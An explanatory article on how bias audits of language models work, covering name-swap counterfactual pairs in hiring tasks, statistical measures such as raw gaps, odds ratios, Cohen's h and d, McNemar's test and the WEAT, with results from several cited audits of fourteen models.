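# Effect sizes and evidence standards for detecting systematic bias in language-model audits

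## What does a bias audit of a language model measure?

A bias audit of a language model tests whether the model's output changes when one feature of the input changes and everything else stays the same. The feature is usually a sign of race or gender, most often a name, and the output is a judgement about a person, such as whether to interview an applicant. Vohra and Ravikiran note in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) that researchers already test models on scoring job applications, recommending credit and drafting assessments of emergency patients. Audits of current models often find small differences, of a percentage point or two, and much of the difficulty is deciding what such a small difference proves.

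### The field experiments behind the method

The method is older than language models. Economists adopted it to study employers because ordinary labour statistics could not settle whether employers discriminate. Employers see far more of an applicant than researchers with survey data do, so a gap in hiring between Black and White workers may reflect something the researchers never observed. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided this problem by inventing the applicants. In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually four per advertisement. They randomly assigned each résumé either a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, or a distinctively Black one, such as Lakisha Washington.

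Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. Because callbacks were rare, this gap meant that résumés with White names received 50% more of them. Applicants with White names needed to send about ten résumés to get one callback, while those with Black names needed to send about fifteen.

A test of this kind, called a correspondence audit, submits applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compares the decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan used résumés that were the same only on average, because an employer would have noticed receiving one résumé twice under two names. Later experiments were much larger. In one, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points,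 according to the literature survey in Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), *Before a Human Reads the Name*.

### One audit from start to finish

A researcher can show the same language model the same résumé under two different names, which the economists could not do with a human decision-maker. Each request starts afresh, so the model has no record of the first version when it processes the second.

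Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such an audit on fourteen models. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and built four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a name from a list of distinctively White names and the other had a name from a list of distinctively Black names. Two inputs that differ only in the feature under test form a counterfactual pair. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether the candidate should get a phone screen. They sent each profile in a separate request and always used the same wording.

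After a few exclusions, this gave 24,024 pairs, or 48,048 answers from each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023 and the oldest in the panel, answered yes for 91% of all profiles. In 22,628 pairs it gave both candidates the same answer, and those pairs cancel out of any comparison. The other 1,396 were discordant pairs, in which one candidate got a yes and the other a no. The candidate with the White name got the yes in 953 of them, and the candidate with the Black name in 443. Dividing the difference, 510, by all 24,024 pairs gives the raw gap, which means the model approved candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often.

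Audits use pairs because a comparison of real applicants can't separate a biased model from a pool in which some groups are better qualified. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) first compared results for 801 real applications for teaching posts in Texas. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when only the top score counted as a pass, but less often when the bar was one point lower. Neither result could separate the two explanations, so the researchers rewrote each application in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two genders, with the qualifications held fixed. They also asked the models to state the race and gender of each invented applicant, which matters because a model can hardly react to a signal it does not detect. In most cases, the answers matched the intended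 group more than 90% of the time.

Comparing the two members of a pair measures the effect of everything that differs between them, which may be more than the pair's label suggests. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymous résumés. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptive wording, such as the adjective "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models they tested estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by roughly 1% to 3%. When the researchers varied the parts separately, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap in the cases where they could detect an effect of those cues. The adjectives and phrases accounted for the rest, so the full gap is larger than the effect of a man's name alone.

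### The statistics in plain words

Audits report results in five statistical terms. The *mean* is the average, so four ratings of 3, 3, 5 and 5 have a mean of 4. The *standard deviation* measures how far values spread around the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Each of those four ratings lies one point from 4, so their standard deviation is 1.

The *standard error* measures how much a mean typically varies from one sample to another of the same size. For independent observations, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, so 100 ratings with a standard deviation of 1 give a standard error of 0.1. Audits use thousands of requests because the mean of many ratings can vary little even when individual ratings vary widely.

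A *95% confidence interval* extends about two standard errors to each side of an estimate. If the average gap is 0.05 rating points and the standard error is 0.02, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.09. The 95% means that if many researchers ran the same study, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues report an interval from 1.82 to 2.43 points. They computed it by resampling whole job advertisements, because four pairs built for the same advertisement are not independent.

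The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no real difference existed. Suppose an audit finds ten discordant pairs and the White name wins nine. If the name had no influence, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of nine to one or worse, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.02. It is not the probability that the model is unbiased, and it does not directly measure the size of the gap. If names had no influence on GPT-3.5-turbo, its 1,396 discordant pairs would have split into about 698 and 698, and chance would almost never produce the observed split of 953 and 443.

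### Rating, deciding, ranking

Gao and colleagues asked for a decision on one candidate at a time. An auditor can also ask for a score, or have the model choose among or rank several candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used all three formats on the same hiring profiles, with five models current in 2026. Their results for Black versus White names show how the unit of measurement depends on the format.

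| Format | What the model returns | Gap, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | A score from 1 to 5 for one candidate | +0.047 rating points (0.002 to 0.092) |
| Decide | Yes or no for one candidate | −0.2 percentage points (−0.5 to +0.2) |
| Rank | An order of four candidates, ties allowed | +0.03 positions (−0.15 to +0.20) |

A slight preference in ratings can leave every decision unchanged, or it can change many if scores cluster near the pass mark. In the *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*, Gaebler and colleagues converted their rating gaps into gaps in hiring rates by setting a pass mark at each possible score. The gaps in hiring rates were a few percentage points, and were largest at the highest pass mark.

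When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to rank four copies of one profile that differed only in name, the models declared a tie every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. These ties give no information about preference, because the instructions allowed them and the candidates were otherwise identical. The ranking figure in the table therefore comes from groups of candidates of unequal quality, arranged so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. This design allows races to be compared across the groups as a whole, and no single request looks like a test.

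Some audits collect freer output. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries, recommend jobs and write a short assessment. The salary estimates consistently favoured men. The job lists were less clear. For GPT-4o-mini, the top five jobs for the male and female versions overlapped only partly, yet the male versions' lists tilted only slightly towards management. Read alone, the different outputs would give different views of the same model.

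### Four questions in one word

When auditors report that a language model is "biased", they may be answering any of four questions, and they often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

Confidence intervals and p-values are used to judge whether a difference exists. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the interval is well away from zero. For GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model in the same audit, the gap was 0.14 points in favour of Black names, and the interval ran from 0.48 points in favour of Black names to 0.21 points in favour of White names. This interval includes zero, so the audit detected no difference, which does not show that none exists.

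An audit must report the size of a difference in some unit. Different units suit different purposes, and the choice can change how large the difference seems. Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters measured within employers. But the model approved nine in ten profiles, so White names received only about 2% more approvals than Black names, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers gave White names 50% more callbacks.

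A large and certain difference may still be limited to a particular model, prompt or task. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the fourteen models with a significant gap in favour of White names. Nine others significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no detectable gap. These results all come from one prompt, applied to entry-level American jobs. Other audits have reached conflicting results with other tasks and wordings.

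Whether the difference matters depends on the consequences of the output, how many people it affects and what else enters the decision, none of which a p-value measures. Bertrand and Mullainathan helped readers judge the importance of the difference they found by calculating that a White name was worth as much as about eight additional years of experience.

### What makes a pattern systematic

A systematic pattern is a difference that keeps the same direction across a stated range of inputs, wordings, tasks or models, and that chance is unlikely to explain. The range is part of the claim. For example, the evidence supports the claim that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names across 6,006 advertisements under one prompt, but results from the other thirteen models contradict the broader claim that language models favour White names.

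In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) distinguish bias, which distorts a result systematically, from random error, which may distort it on any one occasion but "balances out on the average". A model that gave inconsistent decisions on borderline candidates, regardless of their names, could produce thousands of discordant pairs, with about half favouring each side.

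A single unjust decision may well deserve a remedy, but it cannot show which way a decision-maker leans. Someone who tried one résumé on GPT-3.5-turbo could have seen the White candidate advance and the Black candidate fail. That result would have been real, but in 443 pairs from the same audit the Black candidate advanced and the White candidate failed. Human employers' decisions are also mixed. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers favoured White applicants for 111 advertisements and Black applicants for 46. For the great majority of advertisements, they treated the two alike, mostly by calling nobody.

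"Systemic" has a different meaning from "systematic". The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, uses "systemic" for discrimination that "has a broad impact on an industry, profession, company or geographic location". Schwartz and colleagues use it for bias that arises from the procedures of institutions, with or without conscious prejudice. A model that only one small firm uses may show a perfectly systematic preference but affect few people. Recruitment by word of mouth, which the EEOC lists among potentially systemic practices, can exclude a group before there is a résumé on which an auditor could swap the name.

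### What the audit cannot show

A name is only a signal of race or gender. Bertrand and Mullainathan conceded that some employers may not notice a name or read it as intended, and that their results do not represent the average African American, whose name may be less distinctive. They also measured only callbacks, which they could not translate into gaps in hiring or wages. An audit that records whether a model says "yes" to a phone screen has the same limitation.

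Text other than names and pronouns can also reveal an applicant's group to a model. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names and pronouns before the model reads the file. A name-swap audit of this system would correctly find no effect. But when they redacted the real applications in their study this way, race and gender were still predictable from the remaining text, and the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. A null result for names therefore does not show whether the model penalises a group through its dialect or job history.

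Equal treatment also doesn't imply good judgement. A model that answered yes to every application would show a gap of zero but be useless for screening. Gaebler and colleagues did not aim to test whether their models' ratings reflected the candidates' real qualifications. Testing that requires a different kind of study, such as *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), which measures both accuracy and fairness and compares language models with a separate scoring tool called Match Score.

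An audit measures the fairness of a system in use even less directly, because an employer may write a different prompt, rank candidates instead of rating them as the audit did, or pass the scores to a recruiter who overrules some of them. Vohra and Ravikiran, who used synthetic, public profiles, state that their results do not certify any deployed system as fair or unfair, and that clearing a model in one response format does not clear it in others.

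## Which number should express the size of a difference?

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo approved candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than candidates with Black names. In the same 48,048 answers, it rejected candidates with Black names about 27% more often, and when it gave the two names in a pair different decisions, it favored the White name more than twice as often as the Black one. All three figures are correct, but they seem to describe findings of very different sizes because each has a different denominator.

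### One result on seven scales

Several measures require each group's approval rate. If GPT-3.5-turbo's overall rate were exactly the published 91%, the rates would be p = 92.06% for White names and q = 89.94% for Black names. Other measures require only the numbers of discordant pairs, which are b = 953 pairs in which only the White name was approved and c = 443 in which only the Black name was. The total number of pairs is N = 24,024.

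| Measure | Formula | GPT-3.5-turbo | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | p − q, or (b − c)/N | 2.12 points | How common approval is, and how many decisions changed |
| Ratio of approval rates | p/q | 1.02 | How many people the gap affects |
| Ratio of rejection rates | (1 − q)/(1 − p) | 1.27 | How many people the gap affects |
| Odds ratio | [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)] | 1.30 | Both groups' actual rates |
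| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √q | 0.07 | Both groups' actual rates |
| Ratio of discordant pairs | b/c | 2.15 | Every pair that the model treated alike |
| Direction of disagreement | (b − c)/(b + c) | 0.37 | Every pair that the model treated alike |

The size of a ratio of rates depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or rejections, which makes it easy to misuse. The odds ratio avoids this. The odds of approval are the number of approvals per rejection, here about 11.6 for White names and 8.9 for Black names, so the odds ratio is 1.30. Counting rejections instead gives 1/1.30, which is the same difference in the other direction. But readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates, and 1.30 does not mean 30% more approvals. The two ratios are close only when the outcome is rare. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, where callbacks were rare, the ratio of callback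 rates was 1.50 and the odds ratio was 1.55.

*Effect size calculation for proportions*, a statistical software manual page by Champely, gives the formula for Cohen's h. The formula converts each proportion into an angle before subtracting, so the same gap in percentage points produces a larger h near 0% or 100% than near 50%. For example, h is about 0.2 for the difference between 50% and 60%, and also for the difference between 1% and 4%. This makes h useful for planning a study, because differences with the same h need roughly the same number of observations to detect. However, h has no unit that an applicant or an employer would recognise.

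The direction of disagreement ranges from −1, when every discordant pair favours one group, to +1, when they all favour the other. It gives the same information as b/c, but on a different scale.

b/c is also an odds ratio, but it is 2.15 rather than 1.30 because it compares the odds within each profile, while the 1.30 compares approval rates averaged over all profiles. Suppose a model approves one profile with probability u under a White name and v under a Black name, in independent decisions. Only the White name succeeds with probability u(1 − v), and only the Black name with probability v(1 − u). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio for that profile. If the White name multiplied the odds by 2.15 for every profile, a candidate with a 50% chance would rise to 68%, but one with a 99% chance would rise only to 99.5%. Averaging approval rates over a mix of profiles that includes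 many near-certain approvals makes the effect look much smaller. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, call the within-profile comparison "subject-specific" and the averaged one "population-averaged". An audit that reports an odds ratio should state which one it means.

### Fourteen models

Gao and colleagues modelled their audit on the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters at 108 of the largest American employers. They chose advertisements to match that experiment's mix of firms and picked entry-level jobs by words in the title, such as "analyst" or "assistant". They gave the invented candidates schools and past employers suited to the job's area and industry, and took the names from the two field experiments' lists. The fourteen models came from eight providers and were released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers set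 the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 family.

In the table, a positive gap favours White names. The flip rates and directions follow from the published counts.

| Model | Approved | Raw gap in points (95% interval) | b | c | Flip rate | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +0.37 |
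| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | 428 | 467 | 3.7% | −0.04 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% | −0.04 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | 926 | 1,016 | 8.1% | −0.05 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | 786 | 881 | 6.9% | −0.06 |
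| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 381 | 527 | 3.8% | −0.16 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | 404 | 571 | 4.1% | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | 985 | 1,234 | 9.2% | −0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | 543 | 792 | 5.6% | −0.19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −0.27 |
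| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −0.20 |

All thirteen models released from 2024 on lean towards Black names, though four of the intervals include zero. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training meant to make models behave well first reversed the old bias and then, in the newest OpenAI model, removed it. The evidence for the old bias comes from a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo, so the audit can't show whether bias changed between generations or that model was unusual.

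The gender comparison covered thirteen of the models, with 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no detectable gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap but no detectable racial gap. The base rates in the two comparisons do not always match. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of profiles in one and 45% in the other, and Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

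The raw gap is the flip rate multiplied by the direction of disagreement. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 5.81% times 0.365 gives 2.12%. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B have the same gap because each favored Black names in 249 more pairs than it favored White names. But DeepSeek changed its decision in 2,219 pairs and Qwen in only 1,335, so Qwen's changes were more one-sided. Models can also rank in opposite order on the two measures. Llama-3.1-8B has a larger gap than GPT-3.5-turbo, but its disagreements are far less one-sided.

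### Testing the discordant pairs

The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which uses only b and c. If the name has no influence, b should be about half of the n = b + c discordant pairs, with a standard deviation of √n/2, as for n coin tosses. Dividing the observed departure by that standard deviation gives

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A z above about 2 or below about −2 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. For GPT-3.5-turbo, z is 510/√1,396, or 13.7. An auditor who ignored the pairing and treated the two approval rates as coming from unrelated groups would get a z of only about 8, because that comparison counts differences between résumés as noise.

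Gao and colleagues used a version with a "continuity correction", which subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between b and c before squaring. With over a thousand discordant pairs, this only lowers the squared statistic from 186.3 to 185.6, but it matters more in small audits. Fagerland and colleagues compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference and at most 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. The corrected version did so 1.9% of the time on average and the uncorrected one 4.3%, so the correction makes real effects harder to detect. They advise against reporting the corrected test at all. For small samples they recommend the "mid-p" version, which takes the exact coin-toss p-value and subtracts the probability of the precise split observed. For the nine-to-one split used earlier to explain p-values, this lowers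 p from 0.021 to 0.012.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. In the medical study *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, each matched pair of respondents answered many questions, so the answers were clustered by pair. The study warns that ignoring such clusters understates the standard error, and it uses an adjusted test. When Gao and colleagues repeated their test with each advertisement as one unit, none of their conclusions changed.

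A larger sample raises z without changing the gap. With ten times as many pairs and the same proportions, the z for GPT-3.5-turbo would be about 43, and the gap would still be 2.12 points.

### Gaps near 0% and 100%

The scales disagree most when nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails. Here is a gap of two points at four places.

| The two approval rates | Ratio of approvals | Ratio of rejections | Odds ratio | Cohen's h |
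|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| 11% and 9% | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 3% and 1% | 3.00 | 1.02 | 3.06 | 0.15 |
| 99% and 97% | 1.02 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 0.15 |

In each row, two more candidates per hundred succeed in the favoured group. In the third row, that triples a candidate's chance of success. All the scales describe this difference accurately. There is good reason for a candidate to care about the ratio when a job has a 1% acceptance rate, and for an agency counting lost opportunities to care about the two candidates per hundred.

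Raw gaps are also limited when approval rates are near 0% or 100%. A model that approves 99% of one group can't favour another by more than one point, however strong its preference. Test materials can cause this by accident. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), many requests led GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to a near-certain yes or no, whatever the person's age, gender or background. The study therefore also reported results for only those requests whose average probability of a yes was between 5% and 95%. Among these, describing the person as female instead of male raised GPT-3.5's likelihood of a yes by 10.61% on average in Dutch. Filtering shows how much a feature such as gender influences answers that aren't already near-certain, but it doesn't estimate the gap over all requests, so a study that filters should report both figures.

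### Forced choices

When a model must choose one of two candidates, one group's share of the choices determines the other's. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each pair went to each model twice, with the names swapped the second time. With 70 professions and ten job descriptions for each, there were 30,800 requests, of which 30,690 produced a usable choice.

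The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases. All 22 models favoured women, as did the combined results for each of the 70 professions, though the difference for carpenters was not significant. Stating each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%. When "Candidate A" replaced the men's names and "Candidate B" replaced the women's, the models chose A slightly more often, in 52.3% of cases. Alternating the labels between men and women removed the gender difference. In the journal version, Rozado (2026) adds that the models chose women more often in professions where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48.

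Rozado reports a Cohen's h of 0.28, which he calls small to medium. This figure compares 56.9% with 43.1% as if they were the rates of two separate groups, but both come from the same decisions, in which choosing a woman means rejecting a man. The natural comparison is between 56.9% and the 50% expected from a model indifferent to gender, which gives an h of 0.14. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) has separate effect-size measures for the sign test, which compares a share with one half, and for the comparison of two independent proportions. Other forced-choice audits use parity as the benchmark. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which had models choose between résumés with and without sociocultural markers, treats a win rate of 0.5 as ideal for every group.

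The same double counting inflates Rozado's test statistic by a factor of √2, from about 24 in a comparison with 50% to 34. This doesn't change the overall result, but it could change the result for a single model with about 1,400 decisions. If those decisions were independent, a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate would have a rate of about 17%.

The decisions are not independent, though, because each pair of CVs appears twice, with the names swapped. A model that always preferred the stronger CV would choose the woman once and the man once. Only pairs in which the same gender wins both times show an influence of the name, so these serve as the discordant pairs in McNemar's test. The difference of 13.8 points between the two shares equals the percentage of CV pairs in which the woman won twice minus the percentage in which the man did. The shares would be the same whether those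 percentages were about 14% and almost zero or about 44% and 30%.

These 13.8 points are also not comparable with GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12 points, because a forced choice can let a very slight preference between nearly equal candidates decide the outcome. When the same models rated the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women averaged 8.65 and men 8.61. The order of the CVs in the prompt had a larger effect than gender, and the models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time.

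### Shifts that never change a decision

Before a model answers yes or no, it assigns a probability to each. An auditor with access to these probabilities can compute the log-odds, the natural logarithm of their ratio. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) did this for models that label patients HIGH or LOW risk. The label is HIGH when the log-odds of HIGH are above zero, and their distance from zero measures how much more probable the chosen label is than the other.

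Suppose changing a name lowers the probability of a yes from 99.9% to 99%. The log-odds fall from 6.9 to 4.6, a large shift, but a model that always outputs its most probable answer still outputs yes. A fall from 51% to 49% moves the log-odds by only 0.08 but reverses the decision. The larger shift could still matter if the model sampled its answers from these probabilities, because rejections would rise from 1 to 10 in a thousand.

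*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) used BBQ, a set of questions about people designed to elicit stereotypes, to test models that return probabilities for fixed options. When the text does not settle the question, the right answer is to abstain. BBQ's score for such questions is the share on which the model names someone, multiplied by how one-sided those answers are, which is the same structure as the raw gap. A model that names someone in 1% of cases can therefore never score above 1 out of 100. The commercial model Jev abstained on 99.5% of these questions and scored near zero. But when asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave 64% to abstaining, 36% to the judge and nothing to the cook. When scored by its probabilities instead of its answers, Jev leaned further towards the stereotype in all eleven categories.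 For five other models of this type, scoring by probabilities showed the same bias or less, so audits should check for hidden leanings rather than assume them.

Switching from percentage points to log-odds can also change which of two effects looks larger. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to a prompt to push a model towards one of two age groups. In an extreme case, the share of choices favouring one group rose from 47% to 95%, or fell to 2% with the opposite sentence. The increase was slightly larger in percentage points (48 against 45), but the decrease was larger in log-odds (about 3.8 against 3.1) because 2% is closer to 0% than 95% is to 100%.

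When auditors estimate log-odds from counted choices, a share of 100% gives an infinite value. Blandfort and colleagues prevent this by adding 0.5 to each count. The result then depends on sample size. For a share of 100%, the log-odds are 3.7 with 20 choices and 6.0 with 200.

### What to report together

A yes-or-no audit needs to report only four things: the approval rate of each group, the raw gap with its confidence interval, the counts b and c, and the number of pairs. A reader can calculate every other measure in this section from these, but not the other way around. For example, if a model changed its decision in only one pair per thousand, a b/c of 2.15 would mean a gap of less than 0.04 percentage points. For a forced choice, the equivalent is the share compared with 50%, along with how often each group won both presentations of a pair. When the probabilities are available, the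 audit should also report log-odds and state whether any decision changed.

Audits should always report the raw gap, because it is the only measure that converts directly into a number of people. At GPT-3.5-turbo's rates, 10,000 applicants with Black names would receive about 212 fewer approvals than the same applicants with White names. *Effect Sizes*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, also recommends original units wherever readers can interpret them, and it rejects Cohen's labels of "small", "medium" and "large" as arbitrary. In Rozado's result, the women's share is 56.9% whether h is calculated as 0.28 or 0.14, but under Cohen's labels the first value is "small" and the second is below "small".

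Raw gaps can also be compared with those of human employers, provided that the figures measure the same thing. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues compared it with, but almost exactly equal to the main estimate of 2.1 points in Kline, Rose and Walters's *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. That estimate is an average over companies whose gaps varied with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

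## Why can the same gap give a large or a small standardised effect?

When a model rates people instead of approving or rejecting them, the raw gap is a number of rating points. A reader who doesn't know the scale can't judge whether 0.05 points is a lot, so researchers often divide the gap by a standard deviation. The result, a standardised effect, has no unit and looks comparable across studies, but its size depends on which standard deviation they use. A model audit has several, and some can be more than ten times as large as others, so the same gap can look small or large.

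### Three versions of d

*Cohen's d* is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2).

Here M₁ and M₂ are the means, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes. Some studies divide by the plain average of s₁ and s₂ instead, which makes almost no difference when the two are similar.

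*Hedges' g* corrects d's tendency to be too large in small samples. It multiplies d by about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of observations. This lowers d by 4% for two groups of ten, and by less than 0.1% for two groups of 400. Most model audits have large enough samples that g and d are nearly equal. Using g also does not correct for a badly chosen standardiser.

The paired version, *d_z*, divides the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. If both members of a pair have ratings with standard deviation s and correlation r, then

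d_z = d / √(2(1 − r)).

At r = 0.5, d_z equals d. But the résumés in a counterfactual pair are identical except for the name, so r can be close to 1, and at r = 0.99 d_z is about seven times d. Multiplying d_z by the square root of the number of pairs gives the usual test statistic, so d_z is useful for planning a study. It measures how consistently the difference recurs from pair to pair, not its size.

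### One gap, five denominators

Suppose a model scores résumés from 1 to 5, decimals allowed, and the average gap between two groups of names is 0.05 points. This is close to the 0.047 that Vohra and Ravikiran found between Black and White names. The standard deviations below are invented.

| Source of the spread | Standard deviation | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Different applicants | 1.3 | 0.04 |
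| Different wordings of the prompt | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Differences within pairs | 0.141 | 0.35 (d_z) |
| Repeated runs of one prompt | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average scores of different names in a group | 0.04 | 1.25 |

The figure for pairs assumes that the name has the same effect on every résumé, so that the differences vary only because of noise in the two runs (0.1 × √2).

Each denominator, or standardiser, suits a different question. Dividing by the spread between applicants compares the name's effect with the ordinary differences between candidates, which is usually what an employer or a regulator wants to know. The spread between wordings indicates whether rewording the instructions would move a score more than changing the name. The spread between names indicates whether the two groups of names overlap or whether a few unusual names produce the gap. The spread between repeated runs helps show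 whether the gap exceeds the model's own variation, as the next section discusses. If an audit reports "d = 0.5" without naming its standardiser, readers can't tell which spread was used.

### When the noise shrinks

The spread between repeated runs depends on the auditor's settings. For example, lowering the temperature usually makes answers more uniform. If the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001 while the gap stays at 0.05 points, d rises from 0.5 to 5 and then to 50, even though the applicants lose the same amount each time. If the standard deviation is zero, d is undefined.

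Averaging over runs has a similar effect. An auditor who averages 100 independent runs before calculating d gets 5 instead of 0.5, because the standard deviation of the average is a tenth of that of a single run. A measure of size should not grow because the auditor collected more data. The applicant-based figure hardly changes, because averaging over runs does not remove the differences between applicants.

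### The Word Embedding Association Test

Researchers met an early form of this problem before they audited chatbots. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and the cosine between two such lists, from −1 to 1, measures how similarly a model represents the two words. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses these cosines to look for stereotypes. It takes two sets of target words, such as stereotypically male and female jobs, and two sets of attribute words, such as "he" and "man" against "she" and "woman". Each target word gets a score: its average cosine with the first attribute set minus its average cosine with the second. The effect size is

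d = (mean score of target set X − mean score of target set Y) / standard deviation of the scores of all target words.

The denominator is the standard deviation of all the scores from both sets combined, so it increases with the difference between the sets. For two sets of equal size whose means differ by D, and whose scores each have a standard deviation of σ, the effect size is D/√(σ² + D²/4), which always lies between −2 and 2. Cohen's d divides by σ alone, so a d of 5.2 would be 1.87 on this scale.

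The effect size is bounded, but it doesn't measure how strong a bias is. If D is 0.02, a tiny difference in cosine, the effect size is 0.39 when σ is 0.05 and 1.99 when σ is 0.001. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues proved in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* that the effect size reaches its extremes only when all the words within each set have identical scores. When they compared two selections of job titles in DistilBERT, the selection that separated male from female jobs more cleanly had the lower effect size.

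The effect size is also undefined when every target word has the same score, as in a perfectly neutral model, because the denominator is then zero. It can also be zero even when the model associates every word with a gender. For example, if each set contains one job that the model associates with men and another that it associates equally strongly with women, the two sets have the same mean. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the test can confirm a particular stereotype but can't quantify it.

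### Gender attributions in four languages

The same dependence on spread affects audits of current models. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, told six models that they had decided to hire "Candidate A", gave only the candidate's sex, and asked for ratings on a personality questionnaire of 100 statements. They repeated this 400 times for each sex in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese, shuffling the order of the statements and the meaning of the rating numbers each time. The largest differences were in "Emotionality", which combines fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality.

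In Korean, Claude Opus 4.5 gave women an average of 3.224 and men 2.813 on a scale from 1 to 5, a gap of 0.41 points. The standard deviations across runs were 0.206 and 0.196, so d was 2.04. The paper describes this d as five times the difference between Korean men and women, whose own answers to the same questionnaire give a d of 0.41.

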